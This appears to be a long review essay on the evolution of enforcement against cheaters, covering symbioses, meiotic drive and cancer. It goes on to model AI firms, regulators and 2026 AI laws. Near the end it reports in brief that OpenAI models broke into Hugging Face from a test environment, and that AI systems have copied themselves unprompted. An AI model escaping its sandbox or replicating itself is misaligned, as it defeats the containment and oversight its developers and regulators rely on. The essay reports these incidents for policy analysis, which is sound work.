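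In 2011 Kiers and colleagues reported that plants sent more carbon to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus, and that the fungi sent more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more carbon. Each side can therefore penalise the other. A soybean can close off a nodule's oxygen, but a fungus may be connected to several plants, so a plant that withholds carbon takes away only part of the fungus's supply. The fungus can also respond by sending its phosphorus to a neighbouring plant. In Frank's domestication, by contrast, one partner controls the conditions under which the other reproduces.

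## Why do suppressors of selfish genes and selfish cells lose their grip?

Enforcement occurs between organisms with separate genomes, such as a plant and its rhizobia, and also within a single genome, where cheating genes and their suppressors share the same cells.

Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives both chromosomes of a pair the same chance of being passed on. Some genes get into more than half of the eggs or working sperm, which biologists call meiotic drive. The geneticist Sergey Gershenson found an early case in 1925, when he bred fruit flies caught near Moscow. Most of his cultures had about as many males as females, but one had 87 females and seven males (Ferree and Barbash 2007, *Distorted Sex Ratios*). He traced the imbalance to the fathers' X chromosome. When an X disables the sperm carrying a Y, nearly all of the male's offspring inherit that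 X and are daughters.

Drive also happens in females. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of maize chromosome 10 that moves quickly to the side of the dividing cell that becomes the egg. Plants with one copy pass it to 70–83 per cent of their offspring. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues expect biologists to find many more drivers, because drive is easy to miss when it affects no visible trait or when other genes suppress it.

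### How a gene on another chromosome gains by suppressing a driver

In *Mendel's First Law*, Veller (2022) models a driver that harms only individuals with two copies of it. If an individual with one copy passes it to 55 per cent of its offspring, and an individual with two copies loses 20 per cent of its fitness, the driver spreads until these effects balance, with half of the chromosomes carrying it.

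Suppose a mutation on a different chromosome restores fair meiosis and does nothing else. This suppressor spreads even though it never competes with the driver for a place in the sperm.

1. Half of the population has exactly one copy of the driver, and the suppressor makes a difference only in these individuals.
2. In them, it lowers the share of offspring that inherit the driver from 55 to 50 per cent. The suppressor's own copies therefore end up alongside the driver less often.
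3. An offspring with the driver has 10 per cent lower fitness on average than one without it, because half the time it gets a second copy from its other parent.
4. The gain to the suppressor is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

The association between the suppressor and driver-free offspring builds up over several generations, which roughly doubles the gain to 0.5 per cent. Let p be the driver's frequency (not Michod's p), s the share of fitness that individuals with two copies lose, and δ the driver's transmission advantage, which is 0.1 here because 55 per cent is 1.1 times a half. When drive and selection are weak, the gain per generation is about

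**2p²(1 − p)δs**

Genes close to the driver on the same chromosome fare differently, because they usually stay with one version of that chromosome. A suppressor on the version without the driver gains about 5 per cent, ten times as much as one on another chromosome. A suppressor on the driver's own version cancels the driver's advantage but still suffers its harm, so it disappears. A gene there does better by strengthening the driver. If it raised the driver's share of offspring from 55 to 60 per cent, it would also gain about 5 per cent a generation at first. Bengtsson (1990), in *Evolution of the segregation ratio*, likewise found that enhancers linked to a driver promote their own transmission.

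Some real drivers have accumulated such enhancers. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, *Segregation Distorter* kills sperm that carry the rival chromosome. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) note in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* that its chromosomes carry at least three known enhancers. Inversions, flipped stretches of DNA, prevent recombination from separating these genes from the driver.

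### Why selection on a costly suppressor fades

As the driver becomes rarer, the suppressor's gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of the driver's frequency. The table uses the values above and adds a suppressor that lowers every carrier's fitness by 0.1 per cent, whether or not the driver is present.

| Frequency of the driver | Gain from suppressing it | Gain after the suppressor's cost |
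|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | +0.4% |
| 20% | 0.13% | +0.03% |
| 10% | 0.04% | −0.06% |
| 1% | 0.0004% | −0.1% |

A suppressor that lowers its carriers' fitness spreads while the driver is common and declines once the driver is rare. As it declines, the driver can increase again. This happens only if the suppressor lowers fitness even when the driver is absent. A suppressor that acts only in the presence of the driver does little harm to its carriers while the driver is absent.

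The evidence from flies is mixed. The driver *Segregation Distorter* is found in most populations but stays below 10 per cent in each. Chang and colleagues tested 90 strains from North Carolina, of which 88 carried the DNA sequence that the driver attacks. In 74 of these 88, other genes reduced the driver's share of offspring from nearly 100 per cent to below 90. One strong suppressor raised the number of offspring of males carrying the driver from 104 to 225. Suppressors are also common in Texas, where the driver is absent, but not in driver-free populations in Japan. The Japanese flies fit the prediction that suppressors become rare where there is no driver, while the suppressors in Texas may do the flies very little harm or have some other use.

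### The parliament of genes

Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament because a driver harms more genes than it helps. Only its close neighbours on the chromosome can gain, while genes on all the other chromosomes are harmed. *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?* (Leigh 1977) uses "honest meioses" that resist distortion as an example of selection within a population serving the good of the whole.

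In Veller's model, when suppressors arise equally often everywhere in the genome and chromosomes don't recombine, most suppressors come from other chromosomes only if the species has more than 1 + 1/(2δ) chromosomes in a single set. In the example above, that is more than six. Suppressors on other chromosomes can't spread if they lower fitness by more than 0.5 per cent, but those next to the driver's rival can spread even if they lower it by up to about 5 per cent.

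Scott and West (2019) tested Leigh's idea with models in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. They considered genes that gain by distorting a trait of the organism, such as its sex ratio. Following Leigh, they called the genes that gain from the distortion a "cabal" and all the others a "commonwealth".

A suppressor spreads if it lowers fitness by less than the distortion does. In one of Scott and West's examples, the suppressor lowers fitness by 15 per cent, so weak distorters escape it and stronger ones die out, usually faster the stronger they are. Selection also favours stronger distorters until the harm they do outweighs their gain in transmission, so weak ones tend to evolve into the range where suppressors spread. Scott and West think real suppressors often lower fitness by far less than 15 per cent, since silencing a single gene takes a cell few resources.

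Over long periods, new distorters and suppressors keep arising. Scott and West calculate that the average distortion equals the strength of a typical distorter, multiplied by the ratio of cabal to commonwealth and by the ratio of the rates at which new distorters and new suppressors arise. In human females, the cabal of genes that favour an excess of daughters makes up about 4 per cent of the genome, so if the two rates are equal, the average distortion is about 4 per cent of what an unopposed distorter would cause. Genome size and the overall mutation rate cancel out in this calculation.

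But if suppressors arose a tenth as often as distorters, the average would be 42 per cent. The result therefore depends on how easily suppressors arise, which Scott and West's model assumes. The model also leaves out drivers like *Segregation Distorter*, which gain by killing rival sperm rather than by changing a trait. Scott and West's best evidence comes from crosses between fly species, which separate hidden sex-ratio distorters from their suppressors and produce broods with skewed sex ratios.

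### An arms race on a fly's X chromosome

Geneticists have reconstructed much of one such conflict in *Drosophila simulans*, a close relative of the usual laboratory fruit fly.

1. In an ancestor, a copy of a gene for protamine, a protein that packs DNA into sperm, landed between two other genes on the X. According to *Regulatory logic of endogenous RNAi in silencing de novo genomic conflicts*, the resulting gene gave rise to a whole family.
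2. One member of the family, *Dox*, disrupts the development of sperm carrying a Y. Males in which nothing suppresses it have more than 80 per cent daughters.
3. *Dox* then produced its own suppressor. Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, found that the suppressor, *Nmy*, is a copy of *Dox* on another chromosome. Its RNA folds into a hairpin, which the cell cuts into short pieces that match the RNA of *Dox* and silence it.
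4. The drivers multiplied. *D. simulans* now has five *Dox*-like genes and each of its two closest relatives has 12, while more distant species have none. Each of the three species also has two hairpin genes, which match different members of the family.
5. At least one X chromosome escapes both known suppressors in *D. simulans*. *An X-Linked Sex Ratio Distorter in Drosophila simulans* reports that its carriers had 80.5 per cent daughters among 4,208 offspring, although they had inherited both suppressors.

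All this took roughly 250,000 years. The conflict persists, though it is normally suppressed. *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs* reports that disabling the suppressor *Nmy* left males with few sons, and disabling the other suppressor, *Tmy*, made them sterile. A suppressor copied from its target can arise quickly, but because it works by matching the target's sequence, it probably fails once that sequence changes enough.

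Suppressors can also be selfish. Some yeast drivers make a poison that reaches all of a parent's spores and an antidote that protects only the spores that inherit the driver. Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders (2018) found a gene that makes only an antidote (*A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry*). It rescues the spores that inherit it, but spores that inherit neither gene still die.

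*The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted* reports that this yeast family is over 100 million years old. Biologists had long expected drivers to be short-lived, because they either spread through the whole population or are suppressed. In house mice, males with one copy of the *t*-haplotype, a block of driving genes, pass it to 90 to 100 per cent of their offspring. Two copies are lethal or cause sterility, which keeps the block from taking over the population. Presgraves and colleagues know of no confirmed suppressor of the *t*-haplotype, and say it is unclear why suppressors evolve against some drivers and not others.

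One possible reason is that suppressors may have only a small advantage. By Veller's formula, if a tenth of mice carry the block, two copies are lethal, and drive happens only in males, a suppressor with no harmful effects of its own would gain only about 0.2 per cent a generation. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes weak selection, but it implies that even a small harmful effect could keep a suppressor from spreading.

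### Cancer as a failure of control over cells

The cells of a body also have controls on one another's growth, and cancer develops when these fail. Three matter most here:

- Cell death. The gene *TP53* makes a protein that responds to damaged DNA by stopping the cell from dividing or by making it kill itself.
- Limits on division. In most human body cells, the ends of the chromosomes shorten at each division, and cells with very short ends stop dividing.
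- Immune surveillance. Immune cells find and kill cells that display abnormal proteins.

Unlike the cell-death modifier in Michod and Nedelcu's models, *TP53* can mutate. When a cell loses the gene, all its descendants lack it too and survive damage that would kill their neighbours, so control fails first in the cells that benefit from its loss.

Having several controls gives less protection if losing one lets a cell multiply. Suppose a cell has a one in a million chance of losing each of three controls whenever it divides. The chance of losing all three in a single division is one in a million trillion, so with about ten thousand trillion cell divisions in a human lifetime, this would happen in about one person in a hundred. But if a cell that loses one control leaves a million descendants, about one of them will have lost the second control as well, and its descendants can lose the third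 in the same way.

In 1990 Eric Fearon and Bert Vogelstein described the typical order of genetic changes in colon cancer, though they thought the number of changes mattered more than their order. Cells first lose *APC*, which restrains cell division in the gut lining. Mutations in a growth gene called *KRAS* tend to follow, and the loss of *TP53* tends to come late, around the time a benign growth becomes malignant. Other cancers follow other sequences, and in the most common type of ovarian cancer *TP53* is lost early. Some of the order follows from what each control does. For instance, the limit on division affects only cell lineages that have already divided many times, and most human cancers get past it by switching on an enzyme that rebuilds the chromosome ends.

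Tumours evolve much faster than the body's defences. If tumour cells divide once a week, they go through about 1,300 generations in 25 years, while the human population goes through one. But improvements to the body's defences are inherited, while cancers usually die with their hosts, so every new tumour has to overcome the same defences from the beginning. A driver like *Dox* changes more slowly than a tumour, but its improvements are also inherited.

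Selection on the defences also weakens with age. Most cancers become more common in later life, and selection only weakly favours a gene that prevents them after its bearer has finished having children. The defences use a lot of resources and compete with other functions of the body, as *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* points out, so we shouldn't expect selection to produce perfect ones.

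### Do larger animals get more cancer?

A larger body has more cells that could turn cancerous, and taller people do have more cancer than shorter ones. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, contrasts this with the apparent lack of any such pattern across species, a puzzle named after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

Recent studies disagree about whether cancer risk rises with body size across species. In 2022 Orsolya Vincze and colleagues examined deaths among 110,148 zoo mammals of 191 species and found that the risk of dying of cancer was largely independent of body mass. The 2023 version of *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species and found that tumours, including malignant ones, were more common in species with heavier adults. Some species were far from this trend, with tumours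 in 63 per cent of the ferrets examined and fewer than 0.4 per cent of the black-footed penguins.

Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied 263 species in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*. Most earlier work had first calculated the percentage of animals with cancer in each species, which they argue hides the effect of body size. They modelled the number of cancers directly and found that malignant tumours increased with body size in all four classes they studied. For birds and mammals, the slope was 0.126 (95 per cent interval 0.029 to 0.221).

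Critics of Butler and colleagues accept that cancer risk may increase with body size but deny that this resolves Peto's paradox. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto predicted a risk proportional to the number of cells. Simons (2025) makes the same objection in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*. The size of the effect supports them. An Asian elephant is over 30,000 times as heavy as a long-haired fruit bat. If we read the slope as an exponent of body mass, which gives the largest possible effect, the elephant should have less than four times as much malignancy as the bat, whereas a risk proportional to cell number would be over 30,000 times as high. Butler and colleagues have good evidence that larger species get somewhat more cancer, but most of the puzzle remains.

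Larger animals must therefore have better controls per cell, and elephants' extra copies of *TP53* are a possible mechanism. Elephants have about 20 copies, whereas humans have two. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen and colleagues reported that elephant blood cells exposed to radiation were about twice as likely as human ones to kill themselves. This shows that elephant cells react more strongly to damage, but not how much cancer the extra copies prevent. Butler and colleagues found that Asian elephants have less cancer than expected for their size, though not exceptionally little.

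Butler and colleagues also tested whether defences improve as species evolve larger bodies. Birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly had less malignancy than others of the same size. The estimated reduction was 56 per cent for the Asian elephant and 12 per cent for the fruit bat. They take this as a sign that selection for large bodies also improved control over cells. That is plausible, but their measure counts rapid shrinking as well as rapid growth, and they didn't measure any defences.

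### The conditions under which control fails

Across genes and cells, control fails in four kinds of circumstance, though the evidence for them is not equally strong.

- **The cheats can alter the control.** Cancer is the clearest case, because each cell carries its own copies of the genes that restrain it. Suppressors on a separate chromosome avoid this problem, since a driver can't change them.
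- **The cheats find new routes faster than the controls adapt.** This happens within a single tumour in years and in the *Dox* family over many thousands of years. It matters most when a control recognises one specific target.
- **The harm is too small or too late for selection to act on.** Weak distorters persist in Scott and West's models for this reason, and it probably explains much of the cancer of old age.
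- **The control is costly even when there are no cheats.** Success then removes the selection that maintains the control. The mathematics here is simple, but the direct evidence is thin, and the Texan flies show that suppressors can stay common without a driver to suppress.

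## What would be the groups, traits and fitness in a model of AI firms?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. A company that tests a model less can release it sooner, but a serious accident could damage public trust in all of them. They resemble the herders on Frank's pasture in this respect, and several authors have applied ideas from evolutionary theory to the governance of AI. However, biologists can count a worker bee's sons, while companies don't reproduce in this way. To give F_ST or C a value for AI firms, a modeler must first decide what counts as a member, a group and an offspring.

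### Three ways to draw the groups

| | Projects inside a firm | Firms inside a country or agreement | Countries in a world market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Share of a project's budget spent on testing | Share of a firm's computing power spent on safety | Strictness of a country's rules |
| Fitness | Staff and computing power the project gets next year | Revenue, computing power, deployed copies, or imitation by rivals | Share of the world market, or imitation abroad |
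| How the trait passes on | Reused code, staff who change teams | Staff who change employers, copied methods, published policies | Copied laws, firms that relocate |
| Selection between groups | Firms with careful projects outgrow or outlast others | Countries with careful firms gain market share | None, unless countries form blocs |

Projects inside a firm are the closest match to cells in a body. A team that skips some tests can ship its product first and may get more staff the next year, but an accident would harm the whole firm. Management can also apply one review process to every project, much as every cell in a group carries Michod's modifier gene, so no project can leave the burden of enforcement to the others.

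Traits also spread between groups when firms in one country hire engineers from another or adopt its published testing methods. This copying makes groups more alike, as migration does, so F_ST for safety practices may be low even where national rules differ.

Countries in a world market form a single group, so there is no variance between groups (F_ST is zero) and strictness declines whenever it puts countries at a disadvantage. Dividing countries into blocs would create some variance between groups, but two blocs would be too few for cooperation in Traulsen and Nowak's model.

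This is less bleak than it sounds, because governments don't have to care about their share. Suppose a treaty makes one country richer by 1 and its equally rich rival richer by 2. The first country's share of the total shrinks, which the Price equation treats as low fitness, but the country is still richer than before and may well sign.

The measure of fitness matters as much as the choice of groups. A firm that lets anyone download its model may have many copies in use but little revenue. If that firm also spends little on safety, selection could appear to favour safety spending when fitness means revenue and to oppose it when fitness means copies in use.

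### Which terms could be filled with data?

In a made-up example, two AI firms have equal revenue. The first spends 10 per cent of its computing power on safety and the second 2 per cent, so the average is 6 per cent. Over a year, the first firm's revenue doubles and the second's triples. If neither changes its safety share, the revenue-weighted average falls to 5.2 per cent, and the between-firm term of the Price equation accounts for the whole drop. If the first firm instead cuts its share to 8 per cent and the second raises its share to 3 per cent, the average falls to 5.0 per cent, and the term for change within firms accounts for the additional 0.2 points.

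To calculate the between-firm term, an outsider needs each firm's size at the start and end of the year and its safety share at the start. Revenue is often available, at least as an estimate. Safety spending is much harder to compare, since two firms may classify the same work differently even if both publish a figure.

The change inside a firm is also harder to interpret than the change inside a group of cells. The drop from 10 to 8 per cent could occur because careful projects lost budget to faster ones, which is selection among projects, or because the chief executive cut every project's testing by a fifth, which involves no selection. Distinguishing these causes would require project-by-project budgets, which outsiders rarely see.

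Even the between-firm term would be weak evidence about causes, because there are only a handful of leading firms and one popular product could outweigh everything else in the covariance.

### Enforcers that come from outside

AI systems may be easier to study this way than the firms that make them, because people copy them exactly and can record what happens to each copy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, compare the training of one AI model to the growth of a single organism. They compare natural selection to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about using, copying or banning a model. The AI model is then the member, and its fitness is how widely people use and copy it. The trait could be a disposition, such as how readily it cooperates.

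In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, AI models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later players could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Google's Gemini was often below 60 per cent. These are 2024 results from models that their makers have since replaced. Vallinder and Hughes recorded the trait, its inheritance and the payoffs, which nobody has done for firms, but they compared the populations without letting them displace one another, so the experiment did not test selection between groups.

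Hammond and colleagues also want to know the intensity of selection, meaning how quickly agents copy successful peers or how quickly users and developers adopt and drop agents. Researchers can measure it, but usually only for one population and one kind of task.

In these comparisons the regulator is part of the environment, like a predator or the weather. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry treat human control similarly in their 2026 paper on evolvable AI, meaning AI whose parts can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to The Living Library's summary, *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Müller warned in a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research release that evolving systems would be particularly hard to control.

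Boudry's critical essay on the paper, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), disputes how close the danger is, but welcomes more evolutionary thinking about AI risk and agrees that the debate focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because testers judge a complex system by its behaviour and can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. They concede that this is not yet a result of evolution, and copying alone doesn't amount to selection over many generations. The breeder scenario seems to describe today's commercial models better, since firms decide which versions to keep and develop further.

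One proposal from this debate would produce some of the missing data. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want assessors to check whether an AI system can:

- replicate or create new instances of itself;
- pass on prompts, memories, tools or code;
- vary, for instance by rewriting or merging its parts;
- come under selection, for instance through rewards, market performance or evasion of controls;
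- act on its environment through browsers, cloud services, robots and the like.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records, which show the version each new version descended from. A firm could combine these records with counts of how often people use each version to calculate the covariance between a trait and fitness among its own AI systems. Rana and Singh propose the records as a safety measure, though, and don't discuss the Price equation.

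An experiment described in Rainey (2023), *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, shows that outside enforcement can be strong enough to reverse selection within groups. The experimenters filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, of which the green grow faster. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used two samples from each surviving community to start new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both colours persisted.

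A regulator that licensed only firms with a good safety record would do something similar. Rainey considers a version for human societies, in which the law assigns people to groups, forbids migration, and lets groups that reach some target split and replace those that fail. He finds it hard to see what would sustain the body that imposes these rules, and he expects individuals to defect if it disappears. He also points out that societies, unlike beehives, don't leave offspring societies that resemble them. Firms mostly don't either, although the founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI employees was fairly close to a group splitting.

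Rainey thinks a transition involving a person and an AI device is much more feasible. If a law required parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's, each person and their device would vary, reproduce and pass on traits as a unit. This example concerns families rather than firms, and here too a law starts the process from outside. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, his later work sets out the conditions for such a transition but doesn't predict one.

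### Rules that spread from firm to firm

In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) lets the mediator itself evolve. The groups are teams, divisions or firms made up of employees and AI agents. The trait is performance, such as output or accuracy. A group's fitness is its ability to persist and grow, for instance by gaining budget and staff or having others copy its practices. An AI agent's fitness could be how much computing power it gets or how often people use it.

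His example of a mediator is a sanction that grows with each offence. Two members play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are years in jail. Defecting always saves a member one year, because it brings no years instead of one against a cooperator and two instead of three against a defector. The rule adds λ years for each defection on the member's record. If λ is 0.4, defecting stops being worthwhile once the record shows three defections, because the penalty of 1.2 years is then more than the year saved.

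Each firm follows one rule, and rules spread among firms according to what they achieve minus what they cost to run. If a firm produces 10 with sanctions and 6 without them, sanctions spread when running them costs less than 4. Harré avoids second-order free riders in the same way as Michod did, by having the whole firm bear that cost. He also considers rules with no central enforcer, such as answering each defection with one of your own. These cost the firm less, but the members who retaliate bear the cost, which again raises Frank's question of why they would do so.

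In this model, a rule spreads only if it helps the firm succeed. A rule that prevents harm to outsiders but makes the firm less successful would disappear, unless customers, courts or regulators penalized the firm for the harm. Selection between firms can therefore explain why a company stops its teams from undermining one another, but not why it would protect the public without such penalties.

The link to the Price equation is weaker than Harré implies. He adds terms that pair a person's fitness with the performance of the AI systems she works with, and an AI system's fitness with the performance of the people it works with. The Price equation multiplies each member's fitness by that member's own trait, so it does not include these pairings. The performance of a member's coworkers may still affect its fitness, as a group's average trait does in contextual analysis. The equation does need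 a term for the difference between employees and AI agents, because if AI agents perform better and also multiply faster, average performance rises even though neither kind has improved.

Harré lists how to measure his paired terms as an open question. His cases illustrate the ideas but don't test them. For example, lobster fishers in Maine form informal "harbor gangs" that warn intruders, then interfere with their traps, destroy their gear and finally exclude them. He argues that gangs that cooperate well do better over the long term, but he gives no figures for calculating a covariance.

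### A game of users, developers and regulators

Enforcement can also evolve in models from evolutionary game theory. These models assume that players tend to copy others who do better, and are used to work out which behaviour becomes common. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has AI agents play a game with three roles.

1. A user either trusts an AI system and adopts it or doesn't. A safe system gives the user a benefit b_U. An unsafe one gives ε times that benefit, where ε is at most 1 and is negative if the system does harm.
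2. A developer builds a safe or an unsafe system. It earns revenue if users adopt the system, and safety costs an extra c_P.
3. A regulator either enforces the rules or doesn't. If it does, a developer of unsafe AI loses u.

The table shows the payoffs when users adopt, with illustrative values of b_U = 4, ε = −0.5, revenue of 5, c_P = 1 and u = 2. The last column also assumes that the regulator gains 3 whenever users adopt AI and loses 1 when it enforces.

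| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | −2 | 5 | 3 |

A developer does better with a safe system only if the regulator enforces and u is greater than c_P. But as long as users adopt regardless, a regulator always does better by not enforcing, so enforcement dies out. Developers then stop building safe systems. Users now get −2 from adopting, so they stop, and everyone ends up with a payoff of zero.

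The outcome changes if users adopt AI only where the regulator enforces. A regulator that enforces now gets 2, and one that doesn't gets 0, so enforcement spreads. Developers comply, and the payoffs settle at 4, 4 and 2. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), an earlier study of such a game, also found that discerning users lead to effective regulation and trustworthy AI, provided that regulating is not too costly. These users return the benefit of enforcement to the regulator that enforces, as a soybean's own nitrogen supply does for the plant.

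Enforcement can spread by imitation only if there are several regulators and some are more successful than others. A country usually has one regulator for a given industry, so the evolving population would have to consist of countries, states or rival certifiers. Users would also need to be able to choose between systems regulated in different places. The model therefore depends on the choice of units more than one would expect from its three roles.

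Once every regulator enforces, a user who trusts blindly gets the same payoff of 4 as a discerning user who checks. If checking takes any effort, discerning users gradually disappear, and then regulators can stop enforcing. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can choose to investigate developers, which can act as a soft form of regulation. That may spare users some of the checking, but commentators then need a reason to investigate.

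The payoffs also leave out the race between developers. In the game, an unsafe developer saves c_P but takes no customers from a safe one. If releasing early won extra revenue of 2 from rivals, the penalty u would have to exceed 3 instead of 1. A penalty based only on the cost of safety would then be too low to deter unsafe developers.

In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users and developers interact repeatedly, whereas earlier games of AI governance mostly had them meet once. The model treats trusting a developer as checking its system less often. Users' monitoring can evolve, but the model takes regulatory environments as given and compares different ones. The paper concludes that low monitoring costs are important for trustworthy development, and that without the right incentives companies can shift increasing risks onto their users.

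Occasional checks by customers might be enough to make safety profitable for a developer. As a rough calculation, suppose a customer brings the developer 5 per interaction, stays for about 100 interactions, and leaves once a check reveals that the system is unsafe. If the developer saves 1 per interaction by neglecting safety, being safe is more profitable when the customer checks more than about one interaction in 400.

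This assumes that a single check can reveal whether a system is safe. Most customers can't check a system if doing so requires expert testing. Also, if the developer sells the same system to a million customers, its decision depends on their average rate of checking, and each customer contributes a millionth of that average. A customer who never checks is protected by those who do, which makes her a second-order free rider.

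## Which enforcement parameters can be measured in the oversight of AI firms?

Because most customers can't test an AI system themselves, regulators, hired auditors and the AI firms do most of the checking. Governments wrote many of the rules for this in 2025 and 2026. Enforcement produces records such as fines, fees and audit reports, which are the closest equivalent in AI oversight to the egg counts that biologists use for honeybees.

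### What is in force

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027 or later, but the power to fine model providers started on time.

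Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares US state laws in California, New York and Illinois on "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. All three states require these developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but only Illinois also requires an outside audit. New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026. The act gives rulemaking power to a new state office, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

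California has since passed two laws on AI assessors and auditors. Under SB 813, the state will designate organisations with expertise in assessing AI systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary. The other law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a register of AI auditors.

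On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

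| Rule or commitment | When it applies | Who checks | Highest penalty for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines since August 2026 | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| California's frontier AI law | Since January 2026 | State officials | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
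| Illinois SB 315 | Registration from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | An auditor that the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | From January 2027, voluntary | Organisations that the state designates | None |
| California AB 1405 | Register by January 2029 | The state checks the auditors | None |
| White House accord | Since September 2026, voluntary | An external auditor | None |
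| Embedded evaluators | Pledged in September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside the firm | None |

The next table matches the models' parameters to the records that these rules could produce. The new symbol h is the share of the group's resources that unrestrained competition destroys. In Frank's pasture model, unrestrained competition destroys all of them, but among firms it might destroy only some.

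| Parameter | Nearest thing to count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Policing (a) | Breaches found, and penalties compared with gains | Partly measurable |
| Cost of policing (c) | Audit bills, fees and delays | Partly measurable |
| Cost of evasion (d) | Price of each way round a rule | No counterpart |
| Firms in the group (n) | Illinois's list of large developers | Measurable from 2027 |
| Shared stake (r) | Market shares and shared owners | Partly measurable |
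| Leveling (τ) | Payments from winning firms to losing ones | No counterpart |
| Number of groups (G) | Jurisdictions | No counterpart |
| Migration (M) | Staff who change firms, rules that states copy | Partly measurable |
| Damage from competition (h) | Losses that all developers share | Not yet measured |

### How much of a breach's gain does enforcement cancel?

When a firm breaks a rule, Frank's a is roughly the chance that somebody finds the breach, multiplied by the share of the gain that the penalty removes.

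The law limits the second factor. Suppose a firm with $20 billion in revenue skips some safety tests, releases a model early and earns an extra $50 million. In Illinois, the penalty for a first violation can't exceed $1 million. Even if discovery were certain, the penalty would cancel only 2 per cent of the gain, so a would be at most 0.02. The EU could fine the same firm up to $600 million, and a fine that size would cancel the gain on average if the Commission found one breach in 12. It can also order a firm to take a model off the market, which would cancel future earnings too, as Gao reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

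These limits can change quickly. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. In the example, the original penalty would have allowed *a* to reach 0.2.

The chance of discovery is much harder to estimate. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These steps are evidence of effort, but they don't show what share of breaches the office finds.

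One incident suggests that regulators may depend on firms for information. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The EU's enforcement powers hadn't yet taken effect, so the case is weak evidence about how much the office would detect now.

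The Illinois audits will provide better data, but still not a detection rate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each auditor to describe any material deviations from the law and the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report. If an auditor finds three deviations, readers can't tell how many others it missed.

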